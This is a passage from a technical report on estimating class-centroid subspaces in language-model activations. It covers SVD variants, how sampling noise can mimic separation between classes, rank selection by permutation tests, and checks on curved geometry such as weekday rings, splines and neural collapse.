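Neither the weighting nor the choice between the two means affects the subspace if one keeps all $C-1$ directions. Weighting multiplies each column by a nonzero number, which does not change what the columns span. Both means are weighted averages of the centroids, so the columns span the differences between the centroids in either case. COV and the equally weighted method therefore give the same subspace, and the uncentred CPCA adds at most one dimension to it. Weighting matters only when one keeps fewer directions or interprets their order.

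### Pairwise differences

Appapogu and colleagues apply the SVD to the pairwise differences $\mu_i-\mu_j$ instead of the centred centroids. Both methods give the same directions if the classes have equal weights.

To prove it, write $m_i=\mu_i-\bar\mu$ for the centred centroids, which sum to zero. The common mean cancels in every difference, so $\mu_i-\mu_j=m_i-m_j$. Let $D$ be the matrix with one column for each of the $C(C-1)/2$ pairs. Then

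$$\begin{aligned}
DD^\top&=\sum_{i<j}(m_i-m_j)(m_i-m_j)^\top\\
&=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\left(m_im_i^\top+m_jm_j^\top-m_im_j^\top-m_jm_i^\top\right)\\
&=C\sum_i m_im_i^\top-\Big(\sum_i m_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j m_j\Big)^{\!\top}\\
&=C\,MM^\top .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line counts each pair twice and halves the result. The product of sums in the third line is zero because the $m_i$ sum to zero. Since $DD^\top = C\,MM^\top$, $D$ and $M$ have the same left singular vectors, and the squared singular values of $D$ are $C$ times those of $M$.

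The four example classes have six pairwise differences, such as (0, 2, 0, 0) for cat minus dog and (4, 1, −1, 0) for cat minus car. The squared singular values of their matrix are 64, 8 and 8, four times the earlier values of 16, 2 and 2. Multiplying each difference by $\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ reproduces the weighting by class shares.

The differences need a plain SVD because standard PCA software automatically subtracts the mean of its inputs, and the mean of the differences depends on which centroid comes first in each pair. If we list the classes as cat, dog, car and bus, and always subtract the later from the earlier, centring reduces the squared spread along the first axis from 64 to 21.3. If we list them as cat, car, dog and bus, the squared spread falls only to 53.3.

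Another shortcut is to subtract the centroid of one reference class, such as English, from all the others. The resulting columns span the same $C-1$ dimensions, but the order and orientation of the singular directions depend on the reference. With cat as the reference in our example, the squared singular values are 34.3, 3.7 and 2, and the first direction tilts 16 degrees from the animal–vehicle axis towards the cat–dog axis. This happens because the cat centroid is subtracted in every column, so its deviation from the average is counted several times.

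### The common-specific decomposition

The extra step in MEAN-SVD, which makes the common component perpendicular to the subspace, comes from *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2020). That paper applied it to classifier weights. In a handwriting classifier, for example, it split the weights for each writer into a part common to all writers and a part specific to that writer, and kept only the common part. Xie and colleagues later applied the same mathematics to language averages, and *When Less Language is More* (2025) then applied it to the mean activations of large language models at every layer. Punglia and colleagues report that their code matches that paper's released implementation.

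The decomposition approximates the uncentred centroids as

$$W\approx a\mathbf 1^\top+B\Gamma^\top ,$$

where $a$ is a vector common to all classes, the shared *anchor*. The $r$ columns of $B$ are the directions in which the classes differ, and each row of $\Gamma$ holds one class's coordinates along them. So far $a$ is not unique. One could add any combination of the columns of $B$ to $a$, subtract the same combination from each class's specific part, and get the same total. Piratla and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring $a$ to be perpendicular to every column of $B$. The steps are as follows.

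1. Compute $\bar\mu$ and $M$ and take the SVD of $M$, as before.
2. Rebuild the centroids from the leading $r$ directions: $\widehat W=\bar\mu\mathbf 1^\top+U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top$ ($d\times C$).
3. Find the shortest vector $x$ whose inner product with every column of $\widehat W$ is 1, using the pseudoinverse: $x=(\widehat W^{+})^\top\mathbf 1$. The new anchor is $a=x/\lVert x\rVert^2$.
4. Take the SVD of $\widehat W-a\mathbf 1^\top$ and return its first $r$ left singular vectors.

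(The algorithm as Xie and colleagues print it divides by $d$ when it computes the first mean. The divisor should be the number of languages, since otherwise the centred columns do not sum to zero and the proof fails.)

The pseudoinverse hides a simple operation. The condition on $x$ is $\widehat W^\top x=\mathbf 1$, or

$$(\bar\mu^\top x)\,\mathbf 1+V_r\Sigma_rU_r^\top x=\mathbf 1 .$$

The columns of $V_r$ are perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, so the second term must be zero. Hence $U_r^\top x=0$ and $\bar\mu^\top x=1$. If $\bar\mu$ lies outside the span of the kept directions, the shortest solution is $x=p/\lVert p\rVert^2$ with $p=\bar\mu-U_rU_r^\top\bar\mu$. This gives $a=p$, so the new anchor is the common mean minus its projection onto the subspace.

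Let $b=U_r^\top\bar\mu$ be the coordinates of that missing part. The matrix in step 4 is then

$$\widehat W-a\mathbf 1^\top=U_r\left(b\mathbf 1^\top+\Sigma_rV_r^\top\right).$$

Every column is a linear combination of the columns of $U_r$. The $r$ rows inside the brackets are linearly independent because their components perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$ are. The matrix therefore has rank $r$, and its columns span the same subspace as $U_r$. The order and orientation of the directions within that subspace can change, because the squared singular values are now the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_r^2+C\,bb^\top$ instead of $\Sigma_r^2$.

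In the original example, the common mean (0, 0, 0, 10) is perpendicular to all the differences, so $b=0$ and the extra steps change nothing. Adding 3 to the second coordinate of every centroid moves the common mean to (0, 3, 0, 10). With three directions, the new anchor is (0, 0, 0, 10) and the squared singular values are 38, 16 and 2. The direction that separates cat from dog now comes before the one that separates animals from vehicles, although the differences between the classes have not changed. Step 4 puts part of the common mean back into every column, so the matrix is no longer centred.

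The singular values from step 4 therefore do not measure how far apart the classes are, so anyone who wants to rank the directions should use the singular values from step 1. One also has to choose $r$ before running the procedure, because the first direction can depend on it. In the shifted example, the first direction is the animal–vehicle axis when $r=1$ but the cat–dog axis when $r=3$.

If $\bar\mu$ lies inside the kept span, no vector satisfies the condition in step 3, and the pseudoinverse returns a compromise. For two centroids at 7 and 3 on a line through the origin, the anchor comes out as 5.8, although only 0 is perpendicular to the line. The subspace is still correct. $\bar\mu$ is unlikely to lie exactly inside the span when $d$ is in the thousands and $r$ is around ten.

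Whether the extra steps are useful depends on which part one keeps. Piratla and colleagues discard the specific part and use the common one, so the position of the anchor affects their results directly. When they trained with a penalty that pushed the two parts towards being perpendicular, accuracy on characters by unfamiliar writers was 87.3 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent without it. MEAN-SVD instead returns only the basis, and the SVD of the centred centroids gives the same subspace with less work.

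If one keeps all $C-1$ directions, removing the subspace by orthogonal projection maps every class centroid to the anchor $a$. In the shifted example, all four centroids move to (0, 0, 0, 10). Removing only the deviation from the common mean, $U_rU_r^\top(h-\bar\mu)$, moves them to (0, 3, 0, 10) instead and leaves the mean of the centroids unchanged.

### What comes out

The result has three parts: a basis $U_r$, an offset $\bar\mu$ and a set of coordinates for each activation. With the original four centroids and the three coordinate axes as the basis, subtracting the offset from a new activation $h=(1.5,\,0.8,\,0.3,\,12)$ gives (1.5, 0.8, 0.3, 2), so its coordinates are (1.5, 0.8, 0.3). The nearest point in the affine subspace is (1.5, 0.8, 0.3, 10), and the remainder is (0, 0, 0, 2). The same calculation gives coordinates (2, 1, 0) for the cat centroid and (−2, 0, 1) for the car centroid,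 so the new activation is closest to cat. With all $C-1$ directions, the distances between the centroids are the same in these coordinates as in the full space. With only the first direction, the cat and dog centroids can't be distinguished because both have the coordinate 2.

Kumar and colleagues compute coordinates in this way, with the overall mean as the offset. Appapogu and colleagues also use the mean activation, and they attribute much of the advantage of affine subspaces in steering to the offset. The perpendicular anchor $a$, the point of the affine subspace nearest the origin, describes the same subspace as $\bar\mu$ because the two differ only by a vector inside the span. Using $a$ instead only shifts the coordinates: in the shifted example, cat has coordinates (2, 1, 0) relative to $\bar\mu$ and (2, 4, 0) relative to $a$. The coordinates of new activations are comparable only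 if the offset, layer, token position and any rescaling of the activations are the same, so anyone who saves a basis for later use should save these with it.

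## Deciding how many directions to keep

An SVD of the centred centroids of $C$ classes almost always returns $C-1$ directions with nonzero singular values, even if the model does not distinguish the classes. Each centroid is an estimate from a limited number of examples, and two estimates of the same mean differ by chance. Choosing the rank therefore requires separating the directions that reflect real differences between classes from those that reflect only sampling noise.

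### How much scatter the noise adds

Suppose each class has $n$ independent examples. Write the estimated centroid as $\hat\mu_c=\mu_c+e_c$, where $\mu_c$ is now the true centroid and the error $e_c$ averages to zero. If $S_c$ is the covariance within class $c$, the error has covariance $S_c/n$. With $\bar e$ for the mean of the errors, the centred estimate is $(\mu_c-\bar\mu)+(e_c-\bar e)$. Multiplying this by its own transpose gives cross terms that average to zero, so the expected between-class scatter is

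$$\mathbb E[\hat S_B]=S_B+\frac1C\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_c(e_c-\bar e)(e_c-\bar e)^\top\Big].$$

The expected sum equals $\sum_c\mathbb E[e_ce_c^\top]-C\,\mathbb E[\bar e\bar e^\top]$. If $S_W$ is the within-class scatter, the average of the $S_c$, this is $CS_W/n-S_W/n$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[\hat S_B]=S_B+\frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{S_W}{n}.$$

The extra term shrinks as $n$ grows, but it is present in all $d$ coordinates, so an error that is negligible in each one can be very large when summed over thousands of them.

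### Two identical classes

Suppose two classes have 30 examples each and $d=4096$, where every coordinate is independent noise with standard deviation 1 and the classes do not differ. The difference between the centroids in any one coordinate has variance $1/30+1/30=1/15$, so it is typically only about 0.26. The expected squared distance over all coordinates is $4096/15\approx273$, so the centroids are about 16.5 noise standard deviations apart.

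The fitted examples look perfectly separated along the line through the two centroids. Each class forms a cluster with a standard deviation of about 1 around its centroid, and the two clusters are 16.5 apart. New examples of both classes fall into a single cluster about halfway between them, so assigning each to the nearer centroid is right only half the time.

The difference arises because each fitted example is included in its class centroid, while a new example is not. The inner product of a fitted example with itself is about 4,096, and its weight in the centroid is 1/30, so it contributes about 137 to its inner product with the difference between the centroids. Dividing by the length of that difference, 16.5, gives 8.3, which is half the distance between the clusters.

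| Examples per class | Distance between centroids | Accuracy on fitted examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 92% | 50% |
| 7,500 | 1.0 | 70% | 50% |

The last row of the table has the same number of examples per language as the data of Punglia and colleagues. Their centred centroids are less noisy than the table suggests, because centring removes any noise that the translations of a problem share.

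A direction can also reflect a real difference between classes and still consist mostly of noise. Suppose two classes are truly 4 standard deviations apart along one axis, so that a threshold on that axis would classify 98 per cent of new examples correctly. With 30 examples per class, the expected squared distance between the estimated centroids is $16+273=289$, or a distance of 17. The estimated direction then has a cosine of only about $4/17=0.24$ with the true axis, and a threshold along it classifies about 68 per cent of new examples correctly. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine is 0.81 and the accuracy about 95 per cent.

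### Noise imitates a regular simplex

With more than two identical classes, the squared distance between any two estimated centroids has expected value $2d/n$ and relative standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$. For $d=4096$ this relative standard deviation is 2.2%, so all the centroids are almost the same distance apart. They therefore approximately form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four.

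Ten identical classes with 30 examples each would give nine squared singular values between roughly 124 and 150. No direction stands out, and a fresh sample would give nine unrelated directions. Noise alone can therefore make the ten classes look equally different, so any claim that a model represents a concept as a simplex needs a comparison with noise.

### Correlated activations

Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, because the coordinates are correlated and some vary far more than others. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the within-class scatter, one can define the effective dimension as

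$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all the eigenvalues are the same and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. To a good approximation, it can replace $d$ in the calculations above, which makes the false separation about $\sqrt{2d_{\text{eff}}/n}$ standard deviations and the relative spread of the squared distances $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$. With an effective dimension of 100 and 30 examples per class, two identical classes would appear 2.6 standard deviations apart. This is much less than the earlier figure of 16.5 but still enough to classify about 90 per cent of the fitted examples correctly. The squared distances would vary by 14 per cent, so the simplex would be less regular.

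The addition data of Kumar and colleagues show how far activations can be from independent noise. They removed the centroid subspace and compared the largest eigenvalue of what remained with the largest that noise of equal variance in every direction would produce. It was 6 to 8 times as large on average, depending on the model, and up to 27 times as large. If a single component holds 70 per cent of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in Gemma-2-9B, the effective dimension is at most about 2. (Their figure covers all tokens in many texts, so the value within one class at one token position may be quite different.)

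The calculation for independent noise is therefore close to a worst case. How far a particular dataset falls short of it has to be measured, and estimates of $d_{\text{eff}}$ from few examples are too low.

### The same problem in morphometrics

Biologists who study the shapes of bones and teeth ran into this problem with between-group PCA, which is the same procedure. In 2019, two companion papers showed that the procedure can make groups look separate when they do not differ.

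Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, simulated 30 specimens with 300 independent random measurements each and divided them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. The between-group PCA plot showed three separate clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle, and twelve repetitions gave the same result. Four groups with 400 measurements formed a nearly regular tetrahedron. He derived that, for such data, each eigenvalue of the between-group scatter is close to the number of variables divided by the total number of specimens, which agrees with the formula for the expected scatter.

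His simulations with real differences between groups are perhaps more worrying, because the false directions appear alongside true ones. In one, four groups lay at equal steps along a straight line in a space of 400 measurements. The first direction recovered the line correctly. The other two were noise, but they made the sequence of groups look like a cubic curve, which a biologist might well have interpreted as a real pattern of growth. Someone who plots the centroids of ordered classes, such as numbers or dates, could make the same mistake.

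Unequal group sizes also cause bias. A small group's centroid is noisier, so if all groups have equal weight, it tends to lie farther from the overall mean, and the first direction often contrasts the smallest group with the largest.

Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain the effect by what the projection leaves out. The $C-1$ directions contain all the variation between the group means, including its sampling error, but only a small part of the variation within groups. For $N$ specimens with $d$ independent measurements and no real differences, the expected share of the plotted variation that lies between groups is about

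$$\frac{d}{d+N-C}.$$

For 120 specimens in three groups, this is 9 per cent with 12 measurements, 51 per cent with 120 and 75 per cent with 360. For the 60 activations in the two-class example, it is 99 per cent.

Cardini and colleagues also simulated data with the covariances of real marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. The false separation was weaker than with independent measurements but still grew with the number of measurements. It was weakest for the marmots, where ten principal components held 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 56 for the vervets. This is what we would expect if effective dimension matters more than the number of coordinates.

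### Remedies and replies

Bookstein calls the method "always untrustworthy, never authoritative" and also rejects the usual resampling checks. When he left out each of the 30 specimens in turn and recomputed the directions, he got nearly the same triangle every time. This stability isn't evidence that the groups are real, because the refits share almost all their data. When he shuffled the group labels, he also got a triangle every time, but in an unrelated plane. He concludes that in data like these, researchers should use permutation tests only to support a hypothesis, never to reject one.

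His objection is strongest against tests of whether a direction recurs after shuffling. The shuffling result is useful for choosing the rank, because it means that comparing singular values would correctly find nothing unusual in his data. If shuffled labels give singular values as large as the real labels do, there is no reason to keep the directions.

Cardini and colleagues are more favourable to cross-validation, which tests a method on examples it was not fitted to, but they insist on doing it in the full space. In the two-class example, if we compute the direction from all 60 activations and only then split them to test a classifier, the classifier is right every time, because the "held-out" examples helped to determine the direction. We therefore have to split the examples before computing the centroids. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*,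 consider using cross-validation to correct the plots too. If each example is plotted on directions fitted without it, two identical classes overlap, as they should.

Some users of between-group PCA replied that the problem did not affect their own data. *The evolution of the vestibular apparatus in apes and humans* points to the strong correlations among its shape variables and reports that an ordinary PCA showed a similar grouping. A separate clustering analysis also placed most individuals in the right group, although one version did so for only 24 per cent of the gibbons and their relatives. *A Middle Pleistocene Denisovan molar from the Annamite Chain of northern Laos* also checked for the groups in an ordinary PCA first.

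This check is reasonable because a method that ignores the labels cannot use them to create a separation. For activations, a negative result is only weak evidence that the classes don't differ, because ordinary PCA can miss a real class difference, as it did in the first French and German example.

### Simple rules for the rank

An example with ten classes and unit noise in each of 4,096 coordinates helps compare the simpler rules. The true centroids differ along only one axis, with a squared singular value of 400, so a rule should keep one direction however many examples there are. With 30 examples per class, the first estimated squared singular value is about 537 and the other eight are between about 125 and 149. With 1,000 examples per class, the first is about 404 and the other eight are close to 4.

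| Rule | Directions kept with 30 examples per class | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all $C-1$ | 9 | 9 |
| Keep 90% of the squared spread | 8 | 1 |
| Cut at the largest gap | 1 | 1 |

Keeping all $C-1$ directions requires neither a threshold nor a choice of class weights. Punglia and colleagues kept ten directions for their eleven languages, which is defensible with 7,500 parallel examples of each. With few examples per class or many classes, this rule fills the subspace with noise.

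A **share-of-variance rule** keeps the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total. The study of the Denisovan molar used a threshold of about 90 per cent to select ordinary principal components, and kept 18 in one analysis and 24 in another. The problem with using the rule on centroids is that the total includes noise. In the example, the rule keeps seven noise directions at 30 examples per class and none at 1,000, although the classes are the same. It can also discard real directions. In the example with cat, dog, car and bus, the squared singular values were 16, 2 and 2, so a threshold of 80 per cent would keep only the direction that separates animals from vehicles.

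One method is to plot the squared singular values in descending order and cut at the gap where they drop sharply. This works in the table because the one real difference is large. But the biggest gap may lie between two real directions, as it does between 16 and 2, and noise alone can produce a sharp drop. Bookstein ran an ordinary PCA on 60 cases with 600 independent variables of variance 1. The eigenvalues fell from 17.2 to 5.1, and the curve was steepest at its two ends, so it is easy to mistake the bend near the start for a meaningful one.

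**Held-out accuracy.** This rule tests whether the directions generalise:

1. Split the examples before computing anything. With parallel data, keep all the translations of a problem on the same side of the split.
2. Compute the centroids and their SVD from the training part only.
3. For each rank $r$, project the held-out examples onto the first $r$ directions and assign each to the nearest training centroid.
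4. Repeat with other splits, and choose the smallest $r$ whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

Accuracy can level off before all the real directions are included, because a few directions may be enough to tell most classes apart, and one that separates only two rare classes barely changes overall accuracy. It therefore helps to compute centroids from the held-out examples as well and compare their positions with those of the training centroids along each direction. In the example with two identical classes, the training centroids are 16.5 apart, but the centroids of 30 new examples per class would typically be only 0.26 apart along the same direction.

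Kumar and colleagues choose the rank with a permutation test. They also run a five-fold accuracy check inside the subspace, but they fit the subspace to all the problems first, so the check does not test the subspace itself on held-out problems. They use the result only as a diagnostic, and it does not affect the rank.

### The permutation test

The permutation test replaces an assumed noise level with one from the data. Shuffling the labels breaks any link between class and activation while leaving the activations, with all their correlations and outliers, unchanged. Kumar and colleagues use the following version:

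1. Compute the squared singular values $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of the weighted, centred centroids.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that every class keeps its size. Recompute the centroids and their squared singular values.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. For each position $j$, let $\tau_j$ be the 99th percentile of the shuffled values in that position.
4. Keep the first direction if $\lambda_1>\tau_1$, then the next if $\lambda_2>\tau_2$, and stop at the first failure.

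If the first direction fails the shuffle test, the rank is zero and there is no centroid subspace to study. The shuffled data must go through the same processing as the real data, including any rescaling of the activations.

For parallel data, the language labels need to be shuffled separately within each problem. Shuffling them across the whole dataset gives each shuffled class a different mix of problems, so differences between problems add to the noise level even though they cancel in the real centroids. The thresholds are then too high, and the test may reject real directions.

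With the 99th percentile as the threshold, some noise directions can pass more than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose only the first direction is real. The second observed value is then the largest noise value, but the rule compares it with the second-largest value from each shuffle, which tends to be smaller than the largest. A stricter procedure removes each accepted direction from the activations, shuffles again and compares the largest remaining value with the largest value from each shuffle.

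With enough data, most concepts have at least one direction above the threshold. Of the 1,465 combinations of model, layer and concept that had enough examples before any preprocessing, only 20 had none, and the median rank of the others was nine. When each class has hundreds of examples, even a small difference between centroids exceeds the noise. A difference above the threshold is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small and may not let a classifier identify the class of a new example.

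The test also cannot separate a concept from anything that varies with it. If the concept is language and topic is confounded with it, shuffling the labels breaks the link with both, so a direction that encodes only topic passes easily. The test doesn't involve the model's output either, so it can't show whether the model uses the direction.

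## Checking the assumptions about geometry

A permutation test can show that the class means differ by more than chance. Treating their span as the subspace where a model encodes a concept requires further assumptions: that the concept shifts the mean, that a flat subspace fits the concept's shape, that the classes form similar clusters, and that the distances between centroids are informative. The SVD returns an orderly set of directions even if any of these is false, so each assumption needs its own check.

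### Classes that share a mean

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and the second coordinate encodes the verb's number in the same way. The concept is whether the subject and verb agree in number.

| Class | Activations | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agree | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| They disagree | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

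This is the exclusive-or layout. Both centroids are zero, so $M$ is zero and the centroid subspace is empty. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, also fails, because its best weights are zero. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every sentence that agrees and −1 for every other sentence, so a nonlinear classifier can classify every sentence correctly.

A small imbalance in the data can make the method return a misleading direction, which is worse than returning none. If 60 per cent of the agreeing sentences are plural, their centroid moves to (0.2, 0.2) and the method returns the diagonal. With enough sentences, this direction passes the permutation test, but it encodes how many of the two words are plural rather than whether they agree. The agreeing sentences lie at both ends of the diagonal and the disagreeing ones lie in the middle.

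Classes with the same mean can also differ in spread. Suppose two classes are normally distributed around (0, 0), one with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and the other with 3. A threshold of about 2.2 on the distance from the origin classifies 84 per cent of examples correctly, while the best straight boundary achieves only 62 per cent.

Something similar happens with the days of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the seven weekday centroids lie roughly on a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave the model sentences that ranged from certainty about one day to an even split between two, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As uncertainty grew, the activations moved towards the ring's centre, along the line joining it to one of the two days. At an even split they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than at full certainty.

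Now suppose that the two classes are "certain" and "uncertain", and that every day appears equally often in both. In the plane of the ring, each class surrounds the centre, so both centroids lie near it and the difference in radius disappears from the averages. (The classes may still have different means outside this plane.)

To check for such cases, we can train a nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, on some of the activations. We then compare its accuracy on the remaining activations with the accuracy of assigning each one to the nearest centroid. If the nonlinear classifier does much better, we subtract each class's centroid from its activations and compare the covariance matrices of the classes. In the agreement example, the covariance between the two coordinates is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. With 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct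 entries, so we should first reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components.

### Ordered and cyclic concepts

Even when the class means differ, most points in their span may not correspond to any class. For example, if the centroids for the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, the two singular values are equal, at about 1.87, and the centroid subspace is the whole plane. That plane includes the circle's centre, which is equally far from every day's centroid, as well as points a hundred radii away. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from its nearest centroids, Tuesday and Wednesday.

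*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months in language models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for modular addition, such as working out which day comes a certain number of days after another. Moving an activation along the circle changed the model's answer predictably.

A straight line between centroids can give misleading results for numbers too. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied activations for which a model's predictions follow a normal distribution with a given mean. They moved in a straight line from the centroid for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were much more spread out than the original distribution. A path through the centroids for intermediate means kept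 the spread close to its original value.

The curve may also need many more dimensions than the concept has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. A character count is a single number, so the rank of a centroid subspace does not tell us how many quantities the model is tracking.

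A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one that predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but they warn that this score does not mean the counts lie on a line. On a spiral staircase, we can work out how many steps someone has climbed from their height above the ground, even though the staircase curves.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that placing the average activations for different character counts on a twisted curve is efficient. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or require some very long activations. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations have similar lengths. Fitting the curve into a few dimensions has a side effect that the paper calls *ringing*, in which the cosine between two averages falls below zero as the counts move apart, then becomes positive again.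 A heat map of the cosines therefore shows extra stripes, which readers could mistake for a relationship between distant counts.

### Fitting a curve through the centroids

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, replaced the flat subspace with a curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a curve for each concept.

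1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer.
3. Join the averages in order with a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. For weekdays and months, close the curve into a loop.

The spline does not leave the centroid subspace. Every point on it is a weighted sum of the centroids,

$$\sigma(u)=\sum_c w_c(u)\,\mu_c,\qquad \sum_c w_c(u)=1,$$

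where $u$ is the position along the curve. The weights sum to 1 because shifting every centroid by the same vector shifts the whole curve by that vector. Therefore

$$\sigma(u)-\bar\mu=\sum_c w_c(u)\,(\mu_c-\bar\mu),$$

which lies in the span of the centred centroids. So the spline selects a one-dimensional path within the subspace. For the seven equally spaced points on a circle, it is almost exact: halfway between neighbouring days, its radius is 0.998.

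A simpler alternative is to join neighbouring centroids with straight segments. In the same example, the midpoints of these segments lie at a radius of 0.90. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) divides continuous concepts such as temperature and hue into 5 to 10 bins each, then joins the bins' centroids in this way. Both approaches require ordered values, so Appapogu and colleagues fitted splines to days and years but not to animals.

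Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the curve describes the model better than straight lines do. They measured distances between pairs of answers both along the spline and in a straight line, then correlated each set of distances with the distances between the model's output probabilities, measured along a second spline through the average outputs.

| Concept | Correlation using the curve | Correlation using straight lines |
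|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look. A distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbours, so if the steps are of similar size, the distance is roughly proportional to how many places apart the answers are, in both the activations and the outputs. Even centroids that sampling noise had placed at equal distances from one another would give a high correlation if we joined them in the order of their labels.

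Before fitting a spline, we should therefore check that neighbouring classes are close together. Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed route through the seven weekday centroids, without using the calendar, and the route followed the order of the week in every case. Seven points have 360 closed routes, so randomly placed centroids would give the right one about once in 360 attempts. The check is weak for concepts with few values, since four points have only three routes.

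Concepts without an order need a different test for curvature. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) tested emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. Then they made one map directly from these distances and another with Isomap, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, replaces each distance with the length of the shortest route through the links, and draws the map from those lengths. The two maps should be similar if the points lie on a flat surface, whereas Isomap unrolls a curved one.

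The direct map had a V shape, with neutral at the point and the positive and negative emotions on the two arms, and Isomap partly straightened it. Choi and Weber conclude that the curvature is modest and a linear description is a good approximation. With only 20 emotions in one model and 16 in the other, the result probably depends a good deal on the number of neighbours Isomap uses. The same test works on the distances between centroids.

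### What lies between the centroids

A smooth curve through the seven weekday points does not show that the model uses the points in between. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, and phrases for early or late in the day shift the activation towards the previous or the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts with sentences that combined a day with one of 22 clock hours. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

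About 99.8 per cent of the variation among the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation halfway to the next day along the ring, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the early–late direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

They also moved activations around the ring at constant speed. At layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, which suggests seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Wurgaft and colleagues also used layer 28 when they found gradual transitions between days. Late in the model, a small change in the activation changes the output tokens' scores fairly directly, so a smooth response there is weak evidence that intermediate points are meaningful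 in earlier layers.

The step-like pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday tokens from the output, so part of it comes from those tokens. Weekdays are also discrete, and the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature. For those, the equivalent check is to collect activations for intermediate values and see whether they fall on the curve.

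### Comparable clusters and neural collapse

Assigning an activation to the nearest centroid works best when the classes have similar spreads that are small compared with the distances between centroids. Suppose two classes on a line have centroids 6 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The nearest-centroid rule misclassifies 0.1 per cent of the narrow class and 27 per cent of the wide one. Comparing total variance and accuracy between classes would reveal the uneven spreads and error rates.

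In natural text, the weekday clusters overlap considerably. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, from a large collection of web pages. In the plane of the ring, a typical activation was 0.65 ring radii from its day's centroid, while the centroids of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the typical distance from the centroid to 0.23 radii and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, so the original overlap did not mean that the model confuses the days.

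At the opposite extreme, the within-class scatter disappears altogether. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that classification networks approach this state when training continues for long enough. In the last layer, they observed several changes together:

- The activations of each class concentrate around their centroid.
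- The centred centroids approach equal lengths and equal angles, and so form a regular simplex.
- The weights of the network's final classifier line up with the centred centroids.

In this limit, the methods in this report's subject converge on the same subspace. If every activation sits exactly at its class centroid, there is no variation outside the span of the centred centroids, so LDA and a probe have nothing else to use. The classifier also picks the nearest centroid. With centred activation $x$ and centred centroids $m_c$,

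$$\lVert x-m_c\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert m_c\rVert^2-2\,m_c^\top x .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the second when the centroids have equal lengths. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest $m_c^\top x$, which is the classifier's score up to a constant factor.

To measure how close a network is to collapse, Papyan and colleagues compare the two kinds of scatter. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) gives the formula as

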